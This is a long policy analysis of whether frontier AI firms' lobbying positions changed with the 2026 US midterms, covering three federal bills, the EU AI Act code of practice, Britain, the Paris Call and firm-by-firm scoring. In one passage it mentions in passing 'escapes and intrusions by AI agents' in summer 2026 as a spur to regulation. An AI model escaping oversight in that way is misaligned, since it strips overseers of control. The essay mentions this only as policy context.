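Meta changed its staff and its political spending before the election. By 17 October it had taken back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterms, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Three days later, *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* (Allen, 2026) reported that Kaplan, who had built the company's Washington team from scratch, was leaving. Kaplan is a Republican, and *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections* (Hoffman, 2026) noted that he announced his departure just ahead of a projected Democratic wave. On 31 October, Axios reported that Meta was taking steps to strengthen its ties with Democrats.

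Hutchinson (2026), summarising the Axios report in *Meta hires bipartisan political team*, wrote that the executives on Meta's new team had ties to major figures in both parties. Mark Zuckerberg also stayed in contact with Trump. On 29 September a photographer caught him listening to the president outside the White House after a lunch for technology leaders. Meta seems to have been adding political allies while keeping the ones it had, as a large company would before a divided government, whatever it thought about AI safety.

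None of these moves commits Meta to accepting a rule, because a new lobbyist can make the same objections to different officials. In 2024 Meta objected that California's SB 1047 relied on benchmarks nobody had agreed on, and in 2025 it opposed any restrictions on open models. Its position will have changed if it tells a committee that some test is now good enough to be compulsory, or that a regulator should be allowed to stop a company from publishing a model's weights.

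Other reports that the industry softened its stance offer weaker evidence. Axios only predicted that other large technology companies would follow Meta. Elon Musk, whom Hashim counted among the night's biggest losers, responded to the ballot measures by saying that data centres in space looked "pretty appealing right now", which is not a position on frontier AI.

The name and launch date of OpenAI's speed limits are presentation, but if somebody could enforce the shared ceiling, it would be a change in what OpenAI would accept.

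### Three federal bills

Members of Congress moved faster than the firms, producing three substantial bills on frontier AI within a month of the election. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the original FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the proposals, with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. A draft AI bill they published in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. It set a federal floor, which leaves states free to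 go further, and added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte has not formally backed the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act appeared in the first days of December. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a draft text on 2 December.

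| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Government can block a dangerous model |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Approval is the main control | Binding, and set by the government |
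| Self-improving AI | A new risk category | No direct limits | Government can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Strength | About 3 | 4 | 3, at the upper end |

FRONTIER is hard to score because its evaluations have no binding standard that a model must meet. The SAFE AI Act scores below MONITOR because it would not require developers to get approval for every release. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless call it the strongest of the three, with good reason. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before public release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could hold a company to limits on the growth of its models' capabilities or of the inputs used to develop them. The strength scale misses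 much of this because it mostly measures what happens before release.

The SAFE AI Act's weakness is its timetable. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other duties would start after 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election. A firm could support the law in 2027 knowing that a new president would soon decide how seriously to enforce it. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argued that the party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards, but on this timetable most of the bill's duties would not start until late that year.

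The election's clearest effect so far may be on the treatment of state law. Every version of OpenAI's bargain since March 2025 had included relief from state rules on frontier safety, and the June draft shows that a senior Democrat on the issue was then willing to grant some. By December, none of the three bills would override a stronger state law. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

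State law also became a bigger worry for the firms in November. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more states. California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs. Firms that wanted a single set of national rules in 2025 now have more reason to want it, though they are less likely to get it.

### How the bills fit what the firms have asked for

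The SAFE AI Act's text was three days old on 5 December and MONITOR was about as new, so any stance a firm declared on these bills in early December could only be a quick reaction, and silence that week would reveal very little. The firms' earlier requests are a better guide to which clauses they can accept without changing position. The table compares those requests with the bills. Its entries are inferences, not positions the firms have announced.

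| Firm | Fits its earlier requests | Conflicts with them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compulsory tests in the SAFE AI Act, and its limits on growth | A power to block in all three, and the survival of stronger state laws |
| Anthropic | Outside evaluation and a power to block | MONITOR's approval for each release |
| Google | Independent evaluators, as in Demis Hassabis's personal plan | Compulsory tests, since the company itself has backed only voluntary ones |
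| Microsoft | Independent evaluators, if its praise for Hassabis's plan extends to them | MONITOR's approval, which Brad Smith opposed in principle in 2025 |
| Meta | No specific request | Any power to block the release of open models |
| xAI | Early government access, which it has offered voluntarily | Unclear, as it has no general position on frontier rules |

The SAFE AI Act is the best available test of whether OpenAI means its proposed speed limits to be binding. OpenAI published its proposal on 30 November without naming an enforcer, and two days later three members of Congress published a draft of the Act, which would let CAISI enforce similar limits. If OpenAI wants the limits to be binding, it should at least welcome that part of the bill. It could still object to the power to block releases without contradicting anything it has asked for since June.

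Anthropic has less to change, but it may also object to the SAFE AI Act, which would let the Commerce secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. Anthropic's June framework included an optional safeguard that would stop an agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. That same month, such an assessment was used against the company's Fable 5.

Google's 2025 objection to liability does not fully apply to the SAFE AI Act. Google opposed making developers liable for what customers do with their models, but the Act concerns model behavior that nobody intended. Under Google's own principle that whoever controls a step should be liable for it, the developer should sometimes be liable for that behavior.

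A firm's stance may also depend more on the White House than on Congress. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group led by the director of national intelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think that MONITOR would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. Firms that accept outside audits this winter could therefore be trying to satisfy Trump's officials, Schiff, or both.

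### Hashim's prediction for 2027

The morning after the election, Hashim predicted in the newsletter Transformer that AI companies "will tone down their regulatory opposition" because they would not want to upset Congress and would be preparing for a Democratic president in 2028. He thought the trend had already begun. He also expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models, and thought the companies' softer opposition would make Trump more likely to sign it.

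This is a prediction of strategic positioning, and as he worded it, it is easy to fulfil. A company can tone down its opposition by changing its adjectives. It becomes testable when the requests concern named bills. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and any bill already before the present Congress dies with it on 3 January. The sponsors will therefore have to introduce all three in the new Congress, and any clause that disappears on the way will show where somebody pushed. These events would count against Hashim:

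- Google, Meta or Microsoft sends a committee the kind of letter that all three sent California lawmakers against SB 1047.
- OpenAI opposes compulsory testing, which it asked for in June and September 2026.
- A firm praises a bill while a trade association that it belongs to, or a super PAC that its executives fund, works to defeat it.

The lobbying reports for January to March 2027, due on 20 April, will list the bills the firms lobbied on but not which side they took. Evidence of their positions will have to come from letters, testimony and proposed amendments.

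The amendments a firm seeks may be the most revealing, because they can show whether it objects to strict rules or to having many sets of them. A firm that asks Congress to override state laws without changing the federal tests objects to having many sets of rules. If it also wants weaker tests, it objects at least partly to strictness.

Even if the firms do soften their positions, the election may not be the cause, because more dangerous models would also lead them to accept more testing. But more dangerous models would not lead a firm to accept a pause in data centre construction in Ohio, so a softer position there would point to politics. OpenAI's offer to give communities more say, made days before those ballot measures passed, already points to politics.

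Trump's veto power also makes companies' positions harder to interpret. A company that doesn't publicly oppose a bill in the spring of 2027 may have softened its position, or it may expect Trump to veto the bill. If Trump announced that he was ready to sign, the company's response would show which explanation was right.

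## Europe, Britain and other jurisdictions

Frontier AI firms also lobby abroad, so researchers can compare what a firm tells the US government with what it tells another government in the same month. The firm's convictions are the same in both cases, so if its requests differ, either it is adapting to each government or the proposals and its stake in each market differ.

The stage a law has reached also matters. A company may be able to stop a bill by opposing it, but once a law is in force, a company that dislikes it can only comply, lobby for changes or leave. A firm could therefore fight a proposed rule in California and obey a stricter one in Europe without changing its views.

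### OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring. Its drafters had to decide whether a general-purpose model was high-risk merely because somebody could use it to screen job applicants.

Three OpenAI employees raised this with European Commission officials in June 2022, and the company followed up in September with a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published the paper after obtaining it through freedom of information requests. OpenAI wanted four main things:

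- General-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk by default.
- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if people could mistake its output for authentic human work.
- Companies should be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.
- Minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, should escape the high-risk label.

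OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. It set a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training data, and OpenAI said it had supported this separate category. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures and asked politicians to regulate it, but refused when they proposed to make those measures a legal minimum.

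The dates weaken the charge of hypocrisy. OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system, so its view may have changed in between. Altman's statements in May 2023 are a fairer comparison. He made the licensing request on 16 May, and later that month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the warning.

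OpenAI was probably not trying to please EU regulators, since it threatened to leave. The two statements also concerned different models. The American licence would have applied to future systems, whereas the European law would apply to products OpenAI was already selling.

Google and Microsoft had also lobbied in Brussels, arguing that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose models. Google said much the same in Washington under both presidents, but in June 2023 Microsoft asked the Commerce Department to license foundation models themselves.

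### The 2024 elections and a more cautious Brussels

By the time the Act became law in August 2024, a new Parliament had replaced the one that wrote it. In the European elections that June, the Greens and the liberals lost seats, while parties to the right of the centre-right gained seats. The centre-right remained the largest group, and its member Ursula von der Leyen stayed on as president of the Commission. Europe therefore had no change of governing party in the American sense. But her Commission now talked more about competitiveness, and the new Parliament could form a majority for lighter rules without the left.

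In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The elections were not the only possible cause, since Trump had returned to office the month before and his vice-president was publicly criticising European regulation.

### Who signed the code of practice

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties score a 3 on the strength scale. They took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission would gain the power to enforce these duties a year later, by demanding information,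 accessing models or recalling them.

Thirteen independent experts drew up a code of practice that shows developers how to comply with the Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the third is only for developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must still "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

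The table compares each firm's decision on the code with its nearest position in the United States.

| Firm | European code | Position in the US in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Asked California to accept the code, or a federal agreement, in place of SB 53's duties |
| Anthropic | Signed | Endorsed SB 53 |
| Google | Signed | Wanted voluntary tests and opposed broad disclosure duties |
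| Microsoft | Signed | Opposed approval before release |
| Meta | Refused | Opposed SB 53 |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | No general position on frontier rules |

Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the EU's code of practice. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had made similar complaints about California's SB 1047, so its position was much the same in both places. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies that also had not signed.

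xAI's partial signature is more revealing. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported the decision on 31 July. The company said that it "supports AI safety" but that other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions overreached. Five months later it sued California over the law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. In both places xAI resisted rules about data, while it accepted safety duties in Europe and Elon Musk had backed them in California. Few firms separated the two subjects so clearly.

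Google signed the code reluctantly. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. In March Google had also cited trade secrets to the Trump administration as a reason to oppose broad disclosure. Its argument therefore hardly differed between Washington and Brussels, but it signed the European code despite its objections.

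### Why a signature says little about belief

Most of the six signed a code based on rules stricter than those they wanted at home, but this does not show that they favoured the rules. The following example uses invented costs, in millions of dollars, for two companies that would both prefer the Act repealed. The second company publishes its models' weights, which makes the code's duties harder for it to meet.

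| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of obeying the Act | 100 | 100 |
| Extra duties in the code | 10 | 40 |
| Expected cost of disputes after signing | 5 | 5 |
| **Total if it signs** | **115** | **145** |
| Expected cost of disputes without signing | 30 | 30 |
| **Total if it does not sign** | **130** | **130** |

The first company signs and the second refuses, although they have the same opinion of the law. If a bill in California would also cost each of them 100, and lobbying had a 30 percent chance of defeating it, both would gain by spending up to 30 to fight it. The first company would then, for the same reason, be signing in Brussels while lobbying against regulation in Sacramento.

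OpenAI fits this example well, since it agreed to sign the code while lobbying against SB 53. In its August letter to Governor Newsom, it offered California the code's duties, which would have been odd if it considered them harmful in themselves. But it also offered a looser federal agreement as an alternative, so the letter does not show that OpenAI wanted the duties.

### The campaign to delay the Act

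Firms that signed the code also tried to change the law behind it. In June 2025 CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members included Google and Meta, urged EU leaders to pause the Act's implementation. Google announced weeks later that it would sign the code. When Kaplan refused to sign, he cited a letter in which more than 40 European companies had asked the Commission to "stop the clock".

The Commission partly accommodated them. In November 2025 it proposed the digital omnibus, a package that would postpone the main duties for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by up to a year. The package left the duties for models with systemic risk largely intact. The six firms therefore stood to gain more as sellers of AI products than as developers of frontier models, because business customers worried about the high-risk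 rules may put off buying.

No usable record has emerged of what each of the six firms asked for on this package, so it is unclear which of them raised their demands once EU policymakers became friendlier. The trade association's appeal is a poor substitute, since members can disagree with it. The most useful firms to compare would be Anthropic, whose support for rules in the US changed the least, and OpenAI, whose support changed the most.

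### Britain's voluntary system

In July 2024 Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain, after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. America's change of government, by contrast, brought in a party that favoured less regulation. If firms say what the governing party wants to hear, they should have been asking the British government for more regulation even as they asked the American government for less.

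The Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said he would not rush to regulate. In November 2023 he hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the six frontier firms were among the companies that agreed to let governments test new models before release. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, all six promised to publish policies for managing severe risks. Both agreements were voluntary and score a 1. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked Washington to introduce licensing only months before Bletchley, but joining a voluntary scheme is compatible with wanting a law, and Sunak was not offering one.

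Labour then failed to produce its bill. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a speaker complained that ministers had "stalled" and left companies unsure whether to prepare for heavy rules or none (Westminster Brief). In June another peer said that the government feared impeding growth and pointed to the damage regulation had done in Europe (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The government made agreements with the companies instead. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with it in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The agreements cover the use of AI in public services and the economy, and security research. Ministers were therefore seeking services and investment from the same companies they had promised to regulate. Britain also changed the name of its AI testing body, founded in 2023, from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

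Labour never published a bill, so the firms never had to say whether they supported one. Because their silence is consistent with any view of binding rules, Britain's change of government provides less evidence than it seemed likely to.

The firms cooperated with the institute. A minister told Parliament in May 2026 that it had worked with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, including on Anthropic's Mythos, according to Westminster Brief. Some governments with formal powers could not claim as much at the time. But the companies choose what to hand over and can stop cooperating.

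### British demands for a law in late 2026

The escapes and intrusions by AI agents in the summer of 2026 revived the question of whether Britain should pass an AI law. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, also from Labour, promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was less keen on legislation at home. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported his argument that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

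Breese also reported that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the position. Training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to lawsuits from copyright owners, which is different from a ban. A ban would also do little for safety, since the most capable models come from abroad and Britons would still use them.

In October the government took a less direct route, adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The power to test systems would be a far larger change than the voluntary agreements. How much it would require of companies would depend on how often ministers used it.

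The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on 13 October. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), which the committee published before the hearing, listed possible questions, including whether pre-release testing should be "legally mandatory". That June, OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked the US Congress for compulsory tests.

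After hearing the companies, the committee was not satisfied with voluntary cooperation. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. They include:

- no legal power to obtain a model for testing;
- no independent check on companies' safety claims;
- no compulsory reporting of incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt a release.

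The committee's main objection was that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when the institute and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. If the institute found a serious danger and the developer thought it manageable, the developer could still release the model.

A smaller version of the problem arose in December, when the committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of a report by METR, an independent evaluator, which had found that AI was speeding up the company's own research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined in her reply of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers accelerate, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. She also cited in the letter Dario Amodei's principles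 for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

A company can consistently support a law that binds every company while keeping its secrets from competitors. But White's reason applies mainly to publication. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, offering to accept the report in confidence and setting a deadline of 11 December. Confidential disclosure would remove most of the commercial risk, so Anthropic's response to that offer will be better evidence than its first refusal.

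Three days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law. He told the BBC that it was "not something any one country could pass" and might cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). His concern has some basis, since in 2024 Meta withheld versions of its Llama models that process images from the European Union, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. But having no AI law does not guarantee access. Britain had no such law in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer.

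### South Korea

South Korea should offer another comparison. Its parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, while a conservative held the presidency. Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidential election of June 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. Firms' positions under the two governments can therefore be compared on the same law, which avoids the problem that each new government brings its own bills.

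There is no usable record of how the six firms' requests in Seoul compared before and after the election. Their signatures at the Seoul summit cannot show whether those requests changed, because that was an international commitment made under one government. The best future evidence would be two submissions by the same firm on the detailed rules under the law, one from before June 2025 and one from after.

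### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, six days after the US midterms, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed the first signatories, which were six countries and ten companies. The list stayed open, and by the next day the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI.

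Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call. Google, Meta and xAI did not appear on either list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States and China also stayed out, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

Some of the commitments are weaker than they sound. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, but only standards that those authorities have "established or recognized", so the promise adds little in a country that has none. Developers agree to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way consistent with existing practices, so a company that already chooses its own evaluators could sign without changing anything.

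Developers make a firmer promise on shutdowns. They "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop models under their control, even during training and internal use. SB 1047 would have legally required a similar ability in California. OpenAI and Microsoft opposed that bill, but each had other objections to it, so they had not necessarily rejected the shutdown duty. The commitment they accepted in Paris has no deadline, inspector or penalty.

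The declaration also says that signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help, but it does not create one. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacked teeth. The Call sets no shared limit on risk and scores a 1. It is no weaker than what Washington had obtained from the industry. In September, AI executives had signed a "morally binding" promise to police themselves after a White House meeting, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

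Publishing open models does not explain Meta's absence. The signatories include Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which release model weights, and Hugging Face, which hosts them. The signatories acknowledge the risk that users will strip out a model's safeguards, but they also ask governments and companies to preserve the benefits of openness.

Google's absence is more puzzling, because it had signed the European code, which is far more demanding. One possible reason is that the code gave Google an easier way to comply with a law it already had to obey. The Paris Call offered only goodwill, when the US government was not signing either. It is not clear from the list of names which of these mattered to Google, or whether it objected to something in the text.

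### Market access, vague duties or belief

Firms accept abroad some of what they resist at home. None of the six firms left the European market, although the Act compels testing and allows the Commission to recall a model. In June 2026 OpenAI was still asking Congress not to give the US government power to block model releases. Google told Washington that tests should be voluntary, and four months later it signed a code backed by compulsory tests.

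Firms probably obeyed the EU's AI Act, even while their associations tried to delay it, because they wanted access to the European market. That is probably also why Altman withdrew his threat to leave. A company that leaves the European Union gives up a market of about 450 million people. Britain has only about 70 million, so it has less power to insist on its rules, which probably explains its government's anxiety. Britain might have more influence if it copied rules that companies already follow in Europe, since complying would cost them little extra.

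Vague wording helps explain why companies agreed to the summit commitments and the Paris Call. OpenAI and Microsoft could agree to outside testing in Paris because they could still decide when it was appropriate. Vagueness explains less about why companies agreed to the European code, because the Act behind it sets out duties and the Commission can fine companies that ignore them.

Belief is the hardest of the three to detect in these cases, because a firm can obey a law without believing in it. A request that a firm gains nothing by making is better evidence. Anthropic supported SB 53 and signed the European code, while Meta opposed binding duties in both places, so each was at least consistent across two governments with different views. xAI's decision to sign only one chapter is also informative, because it could have refused the whole code, as Meta did, but it accepted the part that constrains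 its most advanced models.

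## Strategy or conviction: the evidence weighed firm by firm

Another check is whether the firms' positions are consistent over time, as well as between countries. Scoring the firms on the strength scale at several dates shows roughly how much of the shift in their positions coincided with a change of government, although the result depends on a few doubtful scores.

### Scores at five dates

The scale runs from 0 (no binding rules) to 4 (approval before release). The scores follow these rules:

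- Each score reflects the strongest duty on frontier models that the firm asked for or accepted within about three months of the date.
- Obeying a law already in force earns no score, which leaves out the European code of practice.
- A dash means that the firm named no position in that period.
- A question mark means that another score would be defensible.

| Firm | Mid-2023 | August 2024 | March 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
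|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 2? | 1 | 3 | 3? |
| Anthropic | 3 | 3? | 3? | 3 | 3? |
| Google | 1? | 1 | 1 | 1? | – |
| Microsoft | 4 | 1? | 1? | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 0? | – | – |
| xAI | – | 3? | – | 1 | – |

Google, Microsoft and Meta get a 1 for August 2024 because they had signed the voluntary Seoul commitments that May. All three also opposed SB 1047.

Excluding xAI, whose two scores are almost two years apart, the firms moved a total of nine steps. Five came between mid-2023 and August 2024, while Biden was president: OpenAI fell by two and Microsoft by three. OpenAI and Meta each fell by one between August 2024 and March 2025, the period in which the president changed. OpenAI then rose by two under Trump. Only two of the nine steps therefore coincided with the change of president. This count is fragile, and it is crude because the steps differ in size.

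| Doubtful score | Alternative | Case for the alternative | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2) and Microsoft (1), August 2024 | 4 for both | Neither had withdrawn its request for licences | Both fall only after August 2024 |
| Anthropic, August 2024 (3) and March 2025 (3) | 2, then 1 | Its own alternative to SB 1047 was disclosure plus liability; in 2025 its condition for compulsory tests was unmet | Its score dips and recovers, much like OpenAI's |
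| Google, mid-2023 (1) | 3 | The industry regulators it favoured could have required tests | Google falls two steps under Biden |
| Google, July 2026 (1) | 4 | Demis Hassabis's plan could count as the company's | Google rises three steps under Trump |
| Microsoft, March 2025 (1) | 3 | It rejected prior approval, not compulsory tests | Microsoft rises, then falls again under Trump |
| Meta, March 2025 (0) | 1 | Its submission was about open models, not testing | Meta never moves |
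| xAI, August 2024 (3) | 1 | Elon Musk may have backed SB 1047 only for himself | xAI never moves |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026 (3) | 4 | The limits they proposed could require permission to exceed | Both rise after the summer |

The first row matters most because, if OpenAI and Microsoft still wanted licences in August 2024, seven of the nine steps coincided with the change of president, rather than two. The lower score fits OpenAI better, because its letter against SB 1047 listed the federal bills it supported and none of them required a licence. There is too little evidence on Microsoft to choose between the two scores.

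The choice of dates also favors Anthropic. In June 2025 Dario Amodei asked only for a duty to publish testing policies, which would score a 2, but no column covers that month. Anthropic deserves a 3 for March because it explicitly asked for compulsory tests and made a stronger request once its Mythos model had provided the evidence. Someone who doubted that the condition would be met could reasonably have scored it lower at the time.

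### Carmakers and other large companies

*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (2026) provides a comparison with business in general. Conway, Hall and colleagues studied 836 companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point between 2008 and 2025. They used language models to search about 52,000 news articles and press releases, and found 9,917 public stances on nine issues that divide the parties, such as climate change, abortion and guns. People checked 200 of these and found that 3.5 percent were not stances.

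Donations and lobbying followed the electoral cycle, but the number of stances did not. That number jumped in months when news coverage of an issue or Google searches for it peaked. Stances were also only loosely related to political spending. Companies that spent 10 percent more on lobbying gave 3.1 percent more in donations but took only 0.7 percent more stances. Conway and colleagues conclude that most stances contribute to a public debate and do little to protect the company's core business.

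AI was not one of the nine issues, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not in the index. More importantly, a frontier firm's position on AI law concerns its core business. Firms commenting on AI rules usually cite their own interests, but only 3 percent of the stances in the study supported a policy that way. Comments on AI rules are therefore closer to lobbying, and the study gives no reason to expect them to be unaffected by elections.

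Conway and colleagues found that firms do not speak more often around elections, but this does not show whether they keep the same opinion afterwards. The study counted stances at each point in a president's term and averaged the counts over four terms, so a company that supported climate rules under Obama and opposed them at the same point in Trump's term would leave the average unchanged.

Carmakers are a closer match, because emissions rules, like AI rules, govern the product itself. In 2019 Trump's first administration revoked California's power to set its own vehicle emissions standards. General Motors, Toyota, Fiat Chrysler and several others sided with the administration in the resulting lawsuit, arguing for a single national standard. General Motors withdrew on 23 November 2020, less than three weeks after Biden was elected. Toyota and most of the others followed in early February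 2021, about two weeks after he took office. The cost of building cleaner cars had hardly changed in that time, so the obvious explanation is that the companies switched for strategic reasons.

In 2025, with Trump back in office, General Motors lobbied Congress to end California's mandate for electric cars. A company that adapts its position to the party in power would be expected to return to its old one, but electric cars had also sold more slowly than GM expected.

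Some carmakers did not follow the government. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than Trump wanted, and the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the deal. The four companies may have had commercial reasons, such as certainty about future rules, but they accepted a conflict with the president that their competitors avoided.

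OpenAI's campaign to "get in sync with the new Washington" after the midterms resembles General Motors' withdrawal. But the cases differ because OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory tests five months before the vote, while Republicans controlled both chambers.

### Preferring a rule and accommodating it

Political scientists studying the American welfare state have faced this problem too. In *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002), Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson distinguished between employers who wanted a policy and employers who supported it because they expected something worse. Historians had cited business leaders' acceptance of the New Deal's social programmes as evidence that business wanted them. Hacker and Pierson thought that many of these leaders were accommodating a government they could not stop. In *The "Problem of Preferences"* (2012), David Broockman examined the same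 problem in business support for Medicare.

Suppose a firm most wants no law, would accept a disclosure law and dreads licensing. It opposes disclosure when Congress is choosing between that and no law, but supports it when the alternative is licensing. Its public position has reversed even though its preferences have not changed.

A firm can therefore accommodate a law without changing its private view of it. Meta's response to California's SB 53 is as clear a case as any in the record, since it fought the bill and called it a positive step after losing. OpenAI's welcome for New York's weakened RAISE Act may be another, because the legislature had already passed the stricter version.

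A firm's preference is easiest to identify when the firm faces no threat of stricter rules. In March 2025 the Trump administration was asking how to remove regulatory burdens, so firms had no need to propose a mild law to avoid a harsh one. Anthropic's request for compulsory tests that month is good evidence of a preference, even though it was conditional. OpenAI's request for a voluntary scheme is harder to interpret. OpenAI may already have preferred voluntary rules, or it may have wanted stricter ones but not asked because the government was unsympathetic.

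### Anthropic's pledge to pause

How firms handle their own models is also evidence. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

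Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment (Anthropic 2026). Firstpost reported its two reasons as "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic 2026) contains industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports with external review and commitments that relate to competitors.

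The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In this invented example, the numbers are the value of each outcome to one firm.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Firm continues** | 4 | 1 |

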